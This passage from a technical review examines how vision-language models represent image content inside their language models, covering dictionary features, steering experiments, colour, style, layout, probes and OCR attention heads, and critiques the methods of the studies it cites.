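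$$\phi = 0.889\,w + 0.458\,v, \qquad \psi = 0.889\,w - 0.458\,v$$

Here $w$ is the shared direction from before and $v$ is perpendicular to it. Activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs separate entries for $v$ and $-v$. With a shared entry for baseball, an image-only correction and a text-only correction, it reconstructs both directions perfectly. Each input activates two entries instead of one.

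If the image and text directions of all concepts differed in the same way, a dictionary could store one shared entry per concept plus two corrections that apply to every concept. For 1,000 concepts, that would take 1,002 entries, instead of 2,000 for separate image and text entries. A constant offset between the modalities, as in the first view, could produce corrections of this kind. If every concept had its own correction, storing them this way would be inefficient.

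The number of single-modality entries therefore depends on how the dictionary is built, even when the model's directions are the same. The angle between $\phi$ and $\psi$ measures separation better, but it also depends on SAEs to estimate the directions.

### Text directions barely work on image tokens

These results all concern CLIP and similar models. *Line of Sight* has more direct evidence about whether images and text use the same directions in a language model. The researchers took pairs of ImageNet categories, such as "hay" and "pizza", and averaged the image tokens of many photographs of each. They then added the difference between the averages to every image token of a hay photograph. When this steering was strong enough, the model described pizza. In one example, it described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting of the original photograph.

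They then tried two kinds of directions taken from text. One was the difference between the two category names in the model's output matrix. For the other, they ran the names through the language model and used the difference between the resulting states at the layer they wanted to steer. Neither worked better than a random direction.

The failure is more complete than the baseball example suggests. If a text direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the effective image direction, adding it would add 58% of its length along the image direction. Its effect should be weaker than the image direction's, but still much greater than that of a random direction, whose similarity in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.02. Either the corresponding directions in LLaVA-NeXT are much further apart than those in CLIP, or the text directions were poor estimates.

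The text directions may well have been poor estimates. Each came from a pair of category names, whereas the image directions were averages over many photographs. Krojer and colleagues found that words in a sentence match image tokens much better than isolated vocabulary items do. A fairer comparison would average the states at "pizza" across many captions, subtract the average for "hay", and add the result at the same strength. The experiment shows that two simple ways of taking a direction from text fail, but it doesn't show that every text direction would.

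Another result in *Line of Sight* could help decide between these explanations. As few as 20 SAE entries were enough to rebuild a steering direction that worked about as well as the original. If the raters had graded those entries, their grades could have shown whether steering directions consist mostly of image-only features. Steering with only the multimodal entries would then test whether shared features are enough to change what the model "sees".

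### Sharing may come after the image has been read

The higher share of multimodal features in late layers may matter less than it seems, because the model seems to make little use of the image tokens there. *Line of Sight* set all the image tokens to zero at one layer and asked the model to describe the picture. This ruined the description in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. Three of the five layers in which raters looked for multimodal features come after layer 12.

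One explanation is that, by the late layers, attention has already copied what the model needs from the image tokens to the text positions. The late layers still process the image tokens because they apply the same weights at every position. Those weights help predict words, so they may push image tokens towards words even when the model doesn't use the result. If so, multimodal features at late image tokens would be a by-product of sharing weights rather than a step in understanding the picture.

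The evidence for this is incomplete because the test measured only coherence. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text read, and the human raters who checked its scores chose the more grammatical description. A fluent description of the wrong picture could get a high score. Steering provides evidence about content, and it also worked best in the early to middle layers. But the additions compared across layers were the same size, and they would have less effect in a late layer if the residual stream has grown by then.

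Other experiments suggest that image tokens remain useful after the early layers, at least for fine detail. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that filtering detail out of the middle layers lowered accuracy on text-reading and chart tasks. The model may need the image tokens only until layer 12 to give a general description, but for longer to answer a question about small print. Repeating the zeroing test with questions about small details and scoring the answers for correctness would show how long the image tokens matter.

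If the image content moves to the text positions, counts that compare image tokens with text tokens measure sharing at the wrong positions. For example, a "cat" feature may be active at the word "is" in "What is on the sofa?" because of the photograph, and Xu and colleagues would count that as a response to text. A better comparison would keep the question the same and change either the picture or a written description of it. If a photograph of a cat and the words "there is a cat on the sofa" activated the same feature at the same later position, the model would be sharing that feature where it produces its answer.

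In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) selected features that changed during multimodal training and seemed to respond to images. Changing the image while keeping the text the same lowered these features' average activation, so they did depend on the image. The researchers then removed features one at a time, only at text positions. In three models, removing one of the features with the largest effects (ten or fewer) lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points. Removing random features from the same layers in one of those models lowered it by 0.5 points.

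These averages are probably too high, because the researchers reported the features with the largest effects and tested each one on the examples that activated it most. Removing a feature for "left of" at text positions could also impair the model's processing of the words in the question. Still, the results suggest that some features at text positions carry image content that the model uses.

### Training a dictionary on image tokens alone

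Batra and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different tokens. They started with SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original language model, before it could accept images. They continued training copies of these SAEs on activations from 50,000 image–question pairs. One copy had to reconstruct only image tokens, another only text tokens and a third both. The activations and training settings were otherwise the same. They measured the error as the fraction of variance left unexplained:

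$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1.

In LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the text-only SAEs had the lowest error, and their entries stayed close to their original directions in every layer. The image-only SAEs had a higher error, and their entries moved far from their original directions in the early layers but stayed closer in deeper layers. The SAEs trained on both kinds of token had a similar pattern.

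This result is consistent with the counts by depth. Directions learned from text fit image tokens poorly in early layers, so training has to change them. The text dictionary fits image tokens better in later layers. The result also agrees with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens already resemble middle-layer text when they enter the model.

Both measures favour text, though, because every SAE started with a dictionary learned from text. The text-only copy had little left to learn, and part of the image-only copy's higher error may come from starting with a dictionary less suited to images. A fair comparison would also train image-only and text-only SAEs from random weights. Batra and colleagues did train one SAE from random weights, but on both kinds of token together. It had the highest error of all, which shows how much the starting point matters.

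Alignment with the original dictionary is also an imperfect measure of sharing. These SAEs reconstruct each token from only its 50 most active entries. An entry that no image token activates is never updated, so it keeps its original direction and counts as perfectly aligned. If late image tokens used fewer entries than early ones, average alignment would rise even if those entries changed just as much. Comparing only the entries that image tokens activate would avoid this problem.

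### Telling a split concept from an image-only one

To find out whether an image-only entry is half of a split concept, a researcher would first have to look for the other half. They could adapt Lee and colleagues' method to a language model by training one SAE on image tokens and another on text without images, then looking for text entries that are active on descriptions of the same pictures. Both SAEs should be trained at a layer where the model still reads the image tokens, such as layer 8 in LLaVA-NeXT.

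The descriptions must mention the details under study. If an image entry responds to the glaze on a bowl and every description says only "a bowl", the search will find no matching text entry, even if the model has a text feature for glaze. Human annotators could write long descriptions that cover texture, lighting and position. The search also needs a baseline, because the best match among 100,000 text entries will show some correlation by chance. Repeating the search with descriptions of the wrong pictures would measure that chance correlation.

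The angle between the partners also needs a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same data won't find exactly the same directions. When Batra and colleagues retrained their text-only SAEs for PaliGemma 2 with a different random seed, corresponding entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Both runs started from the same dictionary, so SAEs trained from scratch would probably agree less. For baseball, the baseline for the 0.58 between image and text would be the similarity between two SAEs trained separately on images alone.

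Next, the researcher removes the glaze entry's contribution from the image tokens and asks the model, "Is the bowl shiny or matt?" If the answer changes, the model uses the entry. The researcher then adds the text partner's direction in its place. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the original, so the overlap alone would restore part of the effect. The control is therefore a direction that has the same overlap but is otherwise random. If the text partner restores the right answer more often than the control does, later layers treat the two directions as the same concept, and the dictionary has split it.

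If detailed descriptions reveal no partner and removing the entry still changes the answer, the entry is a good candidate for a truly image-only feature. To rule out the possibility that the text dictionary has spread the concept over several entries, the researcher could train a linear probe to detect glaze from the model's states as it reads the descriptions, then repeat the substitution with the probe's direction. If removing the entry changes no answer, even to questions about small details, the model may represent something that only images contain without using it.

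## Do colour, texture, style and layout survive inside the language model?

Vision-language models can describe colours, styles and the positions of objects, so some information about each reaches their output. Researchers know less about how the language model represents that information. A full account of each property would cover whether image tokens carry it, at which layers, whether changing it there changes the answer, and whether the model represents text about the property along the same direction in its activations. No study covers all four questions, and none appears to have tested texture directly inside a language model.

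### Colour

Fan and colleagues tested how much information a single image token can hold. They made 70 pictures in which one object or a few characters fit exactly inside one patch, and asked the model what each picture showed, what colour it was and how many objects or characters there were. Thirty pictures showed objects, 20 showed characters on white, and 20 showed characters on a coloured background.

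The model recognized only six objects, but for five of them it also gave the right colour and number. Fan and colleagues say that typical colours, such as yellow for a bus, don't explain these answers. One small patch can therefore give the model several properties at once, though five cases are weak evidence for their claim that tokens do this "routinely". The test also doesn't isolate the token, because the encoder may have spread the object's colour to neighbouring tokens. Deleting the other image tokens before asking would rule out the possibility that the model read the colour from them.

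Answers about colour were much less accurate when the characters and the background had different colours, and the wrong answers tended to be the background's colour. For one picture of the digit 9, the model answered "green", although the embedding lookup found no word related to green near the digit's token at any layer. The answer changed when the researchers changed the colour around the digit, but not when they turned the digit itself blue.

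Fan and colleagues attribute this dependence on the background to further processing inside the language model, but their experiment doesn't test that. The background fills most of the picture, so the model could take the colour directly from the background's tokens. The image encoder could also have mixed the two colours beforehand. If the language model had written the background's colour into the digit's token, the lookup should have found "green" there in some layer, so the example counts slightly against their explanation. They could have tested it by asking their versions of LLaVA-1.5 with attention or feed-forward updates disabled the same colour questions.

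Further processing inside the language model can also help. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of self-attention in three models that use CLIP encoders. When the image vectors contained less context than usual, the language model largely made up for the loss.

It is unclear whether the word "green" and a green patch share a direction. Krojer and colleagues found some colour words among the nearest neighbours of image tokens, which suggests some overlap. A better test would be to take a direction for "green" from sentences, add it to the image tokens of a grey object and ask the model what colour the object is.

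Colour information may be present even if a probe fails to find it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes on 14 frozen image encoders, for tasks that include predicting the distribution of colours in a picture. The researchers compared each probe's score with the scores of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled answers. They warn that a score close to those from shuffled answers may only mean that their probes, which used features averaged over the picture, couldn't recover the information.

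### Style

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used steering to study style. To get a direction for a style such as "cartoon", they took 100 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a cartoon version of the same scene, and averaged the difference at each layer $l$:

$$v^l = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h^l(x_i^{+}) - h^l(x_i^{-})\right)$$

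Here $x_i^{+}$ is the cartoon version, $x_i^{-}$ is the original, and $h^l$ is the state at the last token of the prompt "Describe the style of the image." They then added $v^l$ to the residual stream, one layer at a time, while the model described other pictures. GPT-4o judged whether each description expressed the style. For example, a model described a glamorous portrait of a woman in a hat as Cubist when they added a "Picasso" direction.

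They did the same for entities such as cats, for emotions and for abstract concepts such as justice, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the models. The spread is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of the success rates at different layers. If steering worked equally well in a third of the layers and failed in the rest, the spread would be about 0.33.

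| Concept | Success at the best layer | Spread over layers | Best layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.587 | 0.071 | Two peaks, in the middle and near the end |
| Visual style | 0.257 | 0.338 | All depths |
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.341 | Middle |
| Abstract concepts | 0.253 | 0.429 | Late |

Deng and colleagues conclude that style has a continuous influence across all layers, whereas entities are tied to particular ones. The results for individual models suggest a less interesting explanation.

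| Model | Success for style | Spread for style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.562 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.291 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.215 | 0.253 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.200 | 0.443 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.154 | 0.523 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.118 | 0.488 |

Style looks most widely spread across layers in the models where steering hardly worked. GPT-4o could also count a success when the original description already mentioned the style and the new one kept it. Such successes would occur at every layer and make style look more widely spread, especially in models where steering had little effect. The flat distribution of best layers in Gemma 3 could have a similar cause, since chance partly determines which layer is best when none has much effect. In Qwen3-VL-32B, where steering towards a style worked best, the effect was fairly concentrated in particular layers.

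The larger model in each family was easier to steer towards a style. The pattern of best layers for steering was similar in the two Gemma 3 models but differed between families. Deng and colleagues also write that larger models tend to concentrate entities, style and emotions in fewer layers and spread abstract concepts over more. Their results support this for style and abstract concepts, but not for entities in Gemma 3, where the spread rose from 0.012 in the smaller model to 0.099 in the larger one.

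The main limitation is that the directions come from the last token of the prompt, where the model may already have turned the look of the picture into the word "cartoon", which it is about to write. Adding that direction would then make the model write about cartoons without changing anything visual. In a separate check, steering raised the score of the style's name 85 to 97% as much as a real picture in that style did. We would expect this result whether the direction captured the word or the look.

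So information about style reaches the position where the answer begins, and changing it there changes the answer. The experiment doesn't show how image tokens represent style or whether text uses the same direction. To test the latter, the researchers could extract a second direction from written descriptions of cartoons and compare the two.

### Texture

Deng and colleagues count texture as part of style, and their study seems to come closest to testing texture in the layers of a language model. But their 22 styles include oil painting, sketch and pixel art, which also differ in outline and colour, so the results can't be attributed to texture.

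The direct evidence comes from image encoders and CLIP-type models. For example, Thoreau and colleagues found that strong alignment made textures harder to predict, and Yan and colleagues described a CLIP feature for repeating patterns. Neither finding shows what happens to texture after the connector.

The lack of tests may be partly due to a lack of suitable text. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) notes that research on language and vision mostly dealt with objects and their relations, and therefore adds several written descriptions to each image in an existing collection of textures. Researchers could use such pairs to test whether a photograph of woven cloth and the words "woven cloth" produce the same direction in the model, and whether removing that direction from the image tokens changes the model's answers about the surface.

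### Layout

The evidence on layout is more detailed, but much of it comes from text positions. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for language model features that take on a new role when the model learns to process images. They continued training SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on LLaVA-MORE's activations at text positions, as Batra and colleagues did for their text-only copies. Each dictionary entry kept its number, so they could compare its direction before and after this training.

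They selected entries in three steps:

1. An entry counted as adapted if its direction had changed more than that of three quarters of all entries and if it was active above a small threshold on questions about images. About 5% of more than a million entries qualified.
2. Of these, they looked for entries that were active more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind" than on questions in general. For one entry linked to "above", the odds of being active were 4.3 times as high.
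3. They replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and dropped every entry that stopped responding.

To test whether the model uses an entry, they removed its direction $v$, scaled to length 1, from the state $y$ at every text position:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

They then asked the model about the spatial relation that activated the entry most. Removing one of the entries with the largest effects lowered accuracy on its relation by 6 to 16 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on general questions by less than 1 point. Removing random entries from the same layer changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The entry for "above" was in layer 7, the one for "left of" in layer 12 and the one for "beside" in layer 18.

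This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it judges spatial relations. But as in the similar experiment by Batra and colleagues, part of the loss may come from damage to the model's representation of the word "above" in the question.

The evidence that multimodal training repurposed these features for vision is weaker. Naghashyar and colleagues call the adapted entries "vision-preferring", but they measured activity at text positions and didn't compare it with activity on text without images. Some entries will always fall in the lowest quarter for similarity, even if none has changed much, and SAEs trained on text positions stayed close to their original directions. The third step doesn't fully rule out a response to words, since "positions" is a spatial word.

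The comparison also changes both the model and the training data. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text and the new ones on short questions about pictures, so some directions may have changed because of the data rather than the model. A useful control would continue training the SAEs on Llama's own activations for the same questions, without images. Only changes that were larger in LLaVA-MORE than in Llama would then count as effects of multimodal training.

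To connect the spatial features to the image, the researchers replaced all image tokens at the input with an average image token, then used gradients to estimate which attention heads transmitted the difference to each feature. A small group of heads in the middle layers had the largest estimated effects. In several pictures, one head in layer 13 attended to the relevant objects when the question was about which object was on top of another. But the replacement removes the objects as well as their positions, so these heads may transmit what the objects are rather than where they are.

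Because the features began as directions in a language model, images and text may well partly share them, though perhaps not for every task. According to *A failure of Imagination*, training on images added no visual structure to a model's representations of text.

It is less clear whether image tokens themselves carry layout in a readable form. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of the image encoder and the connector. For relations such as "left" and "above", the probes were less accurate than the model's own answers. However, the vectors were averaged over the whole picture before the probes were trained. If each token recorded only what was in its patch, a cat to the left of a dog would have the same average as a cat to its right, whereas the language model receives the tokens in order and can tell the two pictures apart.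 The researchers attribute the result to a weakness of the encoder, but the averaging could also explain it. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) avoids averaging by training a separate probe for every token position and layer of the model Molmo, although its probes target properties such as the largest object in the picture.

Some of the layout information may already be harder to use by the end of the image encoder. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLaVA-type model repeatedly, each time with image vectors from a different layer of CLIP's encoder. On a benchmark of spatial relations and depth, the model scored 47.3 with vectors from layer 18 and 44.3 with those from layer 23, LLaVA's usual choice. But it scored 46.7 with layer 24, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The clearest evidence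 that layout needs further processing inside the language model is still the drop in object-location performance that Fan and colleagues found when they disabled updates to the image tokens.

### Information that is present but unused

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their image encoders alone on six tasks that depend on visual detail. In one, the model has to pick which of four labelled points corresponds to a reference point. The models often did no better than chance, although the features from their image encoders were good enough to solve the tasks.

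Fu and colleagues tested whether visual information degrades inside the language model. Probes on the visual representations at every layer were about as accurate as the image encoder, so the information was still there. They then tested whether the models had misinterpreted the prompts. Adding trained vectors to the start of the prompt helped somewhat but left most of the problem unsolved. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without an image, which suggests that they relied on patterns learned from text.

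Training the language model worked substantially better. It also reduced the bias in multiple-choice answers and increased attention to the image. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. Comparing an encoder with a full model is a little unfair, because a researcher can tell the probe which points to compare, while the model has to find the labelled points first. Still, the model couldn't have learned to use the visual details if they had been missing from its input.

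Chandhok and colleagues found an even larger difference for dog breeds and bird species. The table shows percentage accuracy at successive stages of three models.

| Model and task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, dogs and birds | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, dogs | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
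| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, dogs | 91.0 | 86.9 | 51.3 | 49.4 |

The two LLaVA-NeXT models received almost equally informative image tokens, but the larger one named the breed much more often. The main obstacle was therefore in the language model, not the image encoder or the connector. Chandhok and colleagues suggest the cause was a lack of training examples, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's conversation data concerned dog breeds.

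Fu and colleagues probed visual representations layer by layer, and their probes remained accurate throughout the language model. Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the token states at the output, which may explain why their third column seems to contradict that result. The final layers prepare the next word, so a detail that is easy to read halfway through the model could be hard to read by the end.

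A probe can also fail because the question has changed. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal?" The answer was always yes, so answering didn't require identifying the breed. They trained a probe at each layer to identify the breed from the last token of the prompt. In the first four layers, the probes worked about equally well whatever the question. At layer 13, replacing the verb "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40%, but accuracy recovered in deeper layers.

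Because the photographs were the same, the recovery suggests that information about the breed was still present at layer 13. The new wording had probably moved the states away from those the probe was trained on. The result also shows that attention copies some visual detail to the position where the answer begins, even when the question doesn't ask for it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) likewise cautions that differences in probe accuracy between layers don't measure how much information was lost. The fall from 88.0% to 30.0% in LLaVA-1.5 therefore doesn't mean that the language model erased two thirds of what it received.

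The evidence from attention is similar. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. This makes it less likely that the error comes from overlooking the region, though it doesn't prove that the model extracted the right detail.

The results on breeds and matching points support the second view, that images carry information captions leave out, more strongly than the results on colour, style or spatial relations do. "Green", "cartoon" and "above" are common words, so a model could represent them through features it shares with text. Breeds also have names, but the training text seldom used them, and the image tokens still carried the information. Matching points are harder to name, because few people have a word for a particular spot on the side of a shoe.

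Models also use these details badly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models perform best when they can link a visual target to a clear name, and that this is one reason they struggle to match unnamed regions and shapes. If so, the second view is right that image tokens contain more than captions express, but a need for that information doesn't explain why it persists. The first view's explanation, based on the loss being on text, is simpler.

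## Is reading text in images a separate ability?

Reading text in images, usually called optical character recognition (OCR), is a hard case because the input is visual but the content is language. A bowl's glaze may have no counterpart in any caption, but the word on a "STOP" sign is one that a vision-language model also receives as a text token. Only the word's appearance, such as its font, is missing from ordinary text. The model could read the sign with machinery used only for that, or with the machinery it uses to copy words from a prompt.

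### Written words in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to both an object and its written name. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

CLIP also mislabels objects that carry a written label. It classifies an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod and a dog labeled "pizza" as a pizza, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* links this weakness to the abstraction of CLIP's neurons, which respond to both the literal and the iconic.

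The mistake doesn't prove that CLIP's image vector mixes up the fruit and the note. If the only descriptions to choose from are "an apple" and "an iPod", a vector that records both the fruit and the note still has to match one description better.

According to *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025), Materzynska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that a linear projection of the embedding can separate a written word from the concept it names. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of CLIP's image encoder. Information about objects built up gradually, while information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. Because attention heads added the information about words, *Dyslexify* defends against misleading written labels by disabling a selected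 group of heads.

In CLIP, a written word and the object it names can activate the same neuron while their representations differ along other directions. This doesn't establish whether the same is true inside a language model.

### Heads that attend to written characters

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Leaving out some details, one head adds this to the residual stream at the current position:

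$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j \, W_O W_V \, h_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_j$ determine which positions the head takes information from, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from the state $h_j$ at each position. Earlier research on language models had found heads that copy words from a long prompt into the answer.

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that do the same with pictures of text. The researchers hid a sentence such as "the passkey is 1234" in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images, and asked the model for the number. A head scores a hit when the model outputs a correct token and the head's highest attention falls on a patch that contains part of the answer. The head's OCR score is the share of the answer's tokens with a hit, so hits on three of four digits give 0.75. The researchers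 counted a head as an OCR head if its score averaged above 0.1 over 1,200 examples and exceeded 0.1 in at least 120 of them.

Baek and colleagues report 91% more OCR heads than text-copying heads, on average. The OCR heads were also more consistent, in that a head active on one token of the answer tended to be active on the others. The two groups overlapped little. Their Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.35 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 in InternVL2-8B.

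They then masked 20 heads at a time and tested the models on documents shown as images and on questions about passages given as text. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model and task | OCR heads masked | Text-copying heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one-page documents | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
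| Qwen2-VL-7B, longer documents | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions (text) | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HotpotQA (text) | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, one-page documents | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, longer documents | 20.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, Natural Questions (text) | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, HotpotQA (text) | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

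Masking OCR heads lowered document scores in both models and hardly affected scores on questions about text. The separation was less clear in the other direction, since masking text-copying heads in Qwen2-VL also lowered document scores, by 5 to 8 points more than masking random heads did. The same asymmetry appeared when Qwen2-VL reasoned step by step about pictures of text. Its ten strongest text-copying heads had an average OCR score of 0.29, while its ten strongest OCR heads had an average text-copying score of only 0.01.

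### The same heads in Qwen, by another count

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. They had Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B transcribe whole pieces of text, tables and formulas, and ranked all heads by how often they attended to the characters being transcribed. They also ranked the heads by how often they copied from a text prompt. The top 20 heads in each ranking had 13 to 17 in common. In Qwen2-VL, which has 336 heads, about one would be expected by chance.

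Disabling the 20 strongest text-copying heads in Qwen2-VL raised the error in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 means nothing matches. Disabling the 20 strongest heads for transcribing text, tables or formulas lowered recall in the text-copying task from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40.

Disabling OCR heads had weaker effects in Qwen3-VL. Its text copying stayed intact with 20 heads disabled. Disabling 27 heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.41 for table heads and 0.34 for formula heads, but only to 0.97 for plain-text heads. Transcribing plain text should be the OCR task most similar to copying text from a prompt, so this result is evidence against a fully shared mechanism.

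Huangfu and colleagues also tested what the shared heads transmit in Qwen2-VL, using pairs of images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". They kept the attention weights from the first image and replaced only what the shared heads copied from the changed character. For text, this moved the model's preference towards the other character by 4.5 logits (units of the score that the model converts into probabilities), compared with 0.7 for random heads. Replacing what the heads copied from elsewhere in the image had no effect. The heads therefore carry the identity of the character, though the shift was never large enough to change the output.

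Most of the apparent conflict with Baek and colleagues comes from how each group describes the overlap. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 heads passed the threshold for transcribing text, and 12 of them were among the 31 text-copying heads. Huangfu and colleagues report this as 92% shared. The Jaccard similarity of the same two groups is

$$\frac{12}{13 + 31 - 12} = 0.375$$

which is close to the 0.35 that Baek and colleagues took as evidence of "clearly distinct" groups. When one group is much larger than the other, the Jaccard similarity is low even if one contains the other almost completely. For formulas, 6 of 7 OCR heads also copied text, and the Jaccard similarity is only 0.19.

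The two papers also define an OCR head differently. Huangfu and colleagues require a head to attend to the character the model is writing at that moment. Baek and colleagues accept any patch of the answer, so a head that attends to the "4" while the model writes "1" still counts. Their criterion for text-copying heads is stricter, requiring the attended word to match the output exactly. Heads that find the passkey without copying its characters would count as OCR heads but not as text-copying heads, which could make the two groups look more distinct than they are.

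InternVL2-8B still differs from the Qwen models, because masking its text-copying heads did not affect its reading of documents. Huangfu and colleagues didn't study the InternVL family. Reading and copying probably use many of the same components in Qwen models and fewer in InternVL2.

Huangfu and colleagues also compared each Qwen model before and after training on OCR. For each kind of content, 17 to 20 of the top 20 OCR heads stayed the same, but their relative importance changed. They conclude that specialization reweights an existing circuit. But their training was only a low-rank update on 12,000 examples, and the models could already read. Such light training would be unlikely to build new heads, so the result is weak evidence about how the models first learned to read.

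### Heads that also name things without text

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) identified heads by what they output instead of where they attend. They printed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and applied the logit lens to each head's output. The heads that most strongly promoted the printed word were mainly in late layers. Disabling the top 10% of heads destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while disabling the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

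The researchers then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to patches with no text. The model output "feathers" when the heads attended to a bird's wing and "branch" when they attended to a branch.

To apply the idea to every patch at once, they added up the copying matrices of the selected heads:

$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V$$

Multiplying an image token by $L$ and then applying the logit lens gives words for that token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this gave "pathway" for a patch of lettering and "cloud" for a patch of sky, from the input layer onwards. LatentLens can also read printed words, but it labelled few tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In that model, the method using $L$ raised the share of interpretable tokens by 40.5 percentage points, according to the same kind of judge. This supports the third view, since many image tokens that LatentLens couldn't label contained information that the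 model can turn into words. It doesn't show that those tokens lie near word embeddings, because the words appear only after multiplication by $L$.

The matrix also works in reverse. If $u_c$ is the row of the output matrix for a word $c$, then

$$v_c = L^{+} u_c$$

is a direction for the same concept in image tokens. Here $L^{+}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $L$. By replacing the direction for "ant" with the one for "iPod", the researchers made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an iPod on a plant stem. Its "glossy, reddish-brown finish" apparently came from the ant.

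These edits help explain why text directions failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT in *Line of Sight*, which took one set of directions straight from the output matrix. Feucht and colleagues found that such directions also worked less well than the converted ones in Qwen3-VL. The image and text directions for a concept can therefore differ greatly even when one matrix relates them across many concepts.

If the same heads output "bike" for lettering and "feathers" for a wing, they aren't specific to reading. Feucht and colleagues call them verbalization heads. Printed words would then be a convenient way to find these heads, because a printed word has one correct transcription, unlike a picture of a bird, which can reasonably be described in many ways.

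Disabling the heads gives weaker support for this account. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it didn't affect accuracy on general questions about images with yes-or-no or numerical answers. On other questions, such as what type of food a picture shows, it hurt accuracy only slightly more than disabling random heads did. If all visual content had to pass through these heads to become words, those answers should have suffered about as much as transcription did. The heads can name objects, but the model seems to have other ways to do that, while it depends on these heads to read.

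Huangfu and colleagues ran a control that seems to contradict the general role. Disabling the heads shared by reading and copying lowered accuracy on questions about whether an object was present by at most 0.6 percentage points, not significantly more than disabling random heads did. But those questions need only "yes" or "no", the kind of answer that was also unaffected in Feucht's test, so a head that supplies a word like "feathers" would not help answer them.

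It isn't clear how much the heads described in the three papers overlap. Feucht's and Huangfu's groups both studied Qwen3-VL-2B, so they could compare their lists of heads. Feucht's reading task was also unusual in that, with the same prompt, the two Qwen3-VL models transcribed about 90% of words on photographs but only 5 to 7% of words on a white background.

Some of these heads probably existed before the model could process images. Earlier work found 11 "filter heads" in the language model from which Qwen3-VL-2B was built. These heads pick items out of a list according to the prompt. Six of them were among the top 10% of heads for reading, compared with about one expected by chance.

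### Removing written words from the residual stream

Attention heads show how text moves from the image to the answer, while Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, studied the model's states directly. They painted over the text in photographs and computed how the states changed. The principal components of these differences gave directions for written text, which they removed from every position at selected layers. Removing directions obtained by painting over other parts of the picture hardly affected reading.

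| Model and directions removed | Loss in reading accuracy (points) | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, none | – | 91.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, five at layers 17–19 | 56.2 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
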